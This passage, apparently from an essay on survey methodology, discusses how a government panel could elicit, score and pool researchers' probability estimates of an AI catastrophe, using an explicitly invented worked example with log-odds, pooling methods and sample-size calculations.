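On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the probability by the same amount, so the distance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 is the same as from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This gives small probabilities as much room as large ones, but the midpoint may act as an anchor. The midpoint is about 1 in 3,200 on a scale from 1 in 10 million to certainty, and about 1 in 32,000 if the scale starts at 1 in a billion. Someone with no firm view who clicks near the middle would seem ten times more optimistic on the second scale. The government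 could give each scale to half the panel and check whether the answers differ.

Reference events, such as dying from lightning, can help people understand the numbers, but a list of mostly rare events may suggest that the answer should be tiny. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results disagreed about whether such examples or the "1 in X" format did more to lower the public's estimates. A fairer list would have one example for each step on the scale, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, and some of the panel would see no list, for comparison.

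A forum comment, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests comparative judgments. For example, is an AI catastrophe by 2050 more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of 1,000? Depending on the answer, the next bag could have 100 balls or 10,000. This avoids asking for a number, but the size of the first bag could be another anchor, so it should vary too. Van der Gaag and colleagues tried a related method, in which cancer specialists chose between lotteries. The specialists found many of the lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical. The method also took too long for the thousands of probabilities in the project, though it could be practical for a panel that needs only five.

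The same comment suggests measuring how well each person handles small probabilities, and excluding those who do badly or giving their answers less weight. A short test could ask whether 1 in 500 is more or less than 0.1%. It would identify people who think a bigger X in "1 in X" means a bigger risk, without favouring either side of the debate about AI.

Karger and colleagues also recommend a logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts of rare events. The usual Brier score is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is ln *f*, and higher scores are better. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 1.960 and 2.000, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who gave the disaster zero would get a logarithmic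 score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset. This discourages careless zeros, but only for events that the organisers would survive and be able to score.

### The panel's answers

Suppose the government asks its 200 researchers for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. All the numbers in this example are invented. Half the researchers answer in percentages, split evenly among 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The other half answer in odds, split evenly among 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200, 1 in 100, 1 in 25 and 1 in 5.

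A difference of four percentage points means something quite different at 50% than at 5%, so it helps to compare the groups in log-odds:

log-odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The average log-odds are −2.90 for the percentage group and −4.27 for the odds group. The gap of 1.38 means the odds are about four times as high when people answer in percentages (e^1.38 ≈ 4.0). The 95% interval for this ratio is about 2.5 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

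To pool the answers by the geometric mean of odds, the analyst averages everyone's log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The average log-odds is −3.58, which is a probability of 2.7%.

| Method | Percentages | Odds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Mean | 9.6% | 5.1% | 7.4% |

The pooled median is 3%, halfway between the two middle answers of 2% and 4%, although nobody answered 3%. The geometric mean uses every answer but doesn't work with an answer of zero, whose log-odds are minus infinity. Analysts usually replace zeros with a very small number. If ten of the 200 researchers had answered zero, replacing those zeros with 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 would lower the pooled odds by about a fifth.

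Hanea and colleagues' results don't strongly favour any of these methods. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, using the replication predictions and two sets of geopolitical forecasts. The plain mean and the median were usually among the worst, and the mean of log-odds was mostly in the middle, but the differences were small.

The best method overall was "extremising", which moves the average further from 50%. It would be a bad choice here because it works when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, and analysts have to know some outcomes to decide how far to move it. The setting that worked for the replication predictions would turn a 10% chance of catastrophe into about 0.01%.

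Since the mean is more than twice the median, the government should choose how to summarize the answers before seeing them. Jiang and colleagues recommend publicly registering the whole plan in advance. They also suggest recording why people decline to take part, which would be useful for a panel on AI because some researchers object to questions about extinction.

The government could then report "about 3%, with a median of 5% from researchers who answered in percentages and 1% from those who answered in odds". It should add that the middle 80% of individual answers ran from 0.5% to 20%. The range from 1% to 5% shows only how much the answer format changes the median, and the true probability could easily be outside it. If a policy makes sense at 5% but not at 1%, the decision depends on which answer format the government uses.

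### How many researchers it takes

A panel of 200 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a *d* of about 0.4. The format effect in the example would be twice that, but real effects of wording can be much smaller. AI Impacts found a difference with a *d* of about 0.13 when it named loss of control, and detecting that would take around 1,900 people.

An effect of distance would be even harder to detect. If changing the date affected risk estimates as much as it affected abstraction in the multilab replication, a study would need 4,927 people, more than the 2,778 who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey or the roughly 4,250 who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15%, that would take about 33,000 invitations, but AI Impacts had only 18,459 working addresses. If distance works only by making people think more abstractly, its effect on risk estimates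 is probably smaller, and detecting a *d* of 0.06 would take about 8,700 people.

There is a way to manage with fewer. Everyone could first answer a related question in the same wording, such as the chance that AI causes an accident that kills 50 people. An analyst can then adjust for how worried each person already was. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, the number of people needed falls from *N* to

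*N*(1 − *r*²)

If answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls from 4,927 to about 2,500 people, slightly fewer than answered AI Impacts' three extinction questions in 2023. But the first question may also anchor answers to the second and shrink the effect being studied. Members of the public would be easier to recruit than researchers, but they may not respond to distance in the same way.

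For most panels, a null result on distance will be very weak evidence that distance has no effect. The government can reasonably test for wording effects and leave tests of distance to much larger studies.

### Whether to correct the numbers

Officials will often want one number, and averaging the versions is a defensible way to get it. The error of an average is never larger than the average error of the numbers in it. If the true figure were 2%, the groups' medians of 5% and 1% would be off by three points and one point, or two on average, while their average of 3% would be off by one. Someone who doesn't know which version is better should therefore prefer the average to picking one at random.

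But if the true figure were 0.01%, the results from both versions and their average would all be far too high. Averaging also hides disagreement. An official who sees only "3%" may assume that researchers roughly agree on it, when hardly any would give that answer and half might have given a different one in another format. It is better to publish the average with the result for each version, and to use the average alone only when a calculation needs a single input.

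Correcting for psychological distance is tempting but hard to justify. A campaigner might argue that researchers underestimate the danger because it feels remote, and that a vivid story would correct this. That is partly right, because a story can remind people of a route to catastrophe they had forgotten, and they should then raise their estimates.

A vivid story also adds details, which can inflate estimates on their own. Higher estimates after the story could mean that the danger felt closer, that people learned something, or that the details misled them. Time has such a small effect on abstraction in replications that, if distance works through abstraction, the story could easily add a bigger error than the one it was meant to remove.

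If the government wants to try using a vivid story anyway, it should get everyone's estimate first and then give the story to a random half of the panel. The other half could read an equally detailed story about a future in which people keep AI under control. Researchers who change their estimates should say what they learned, so that readers can judge whether it was a good reason to change them.
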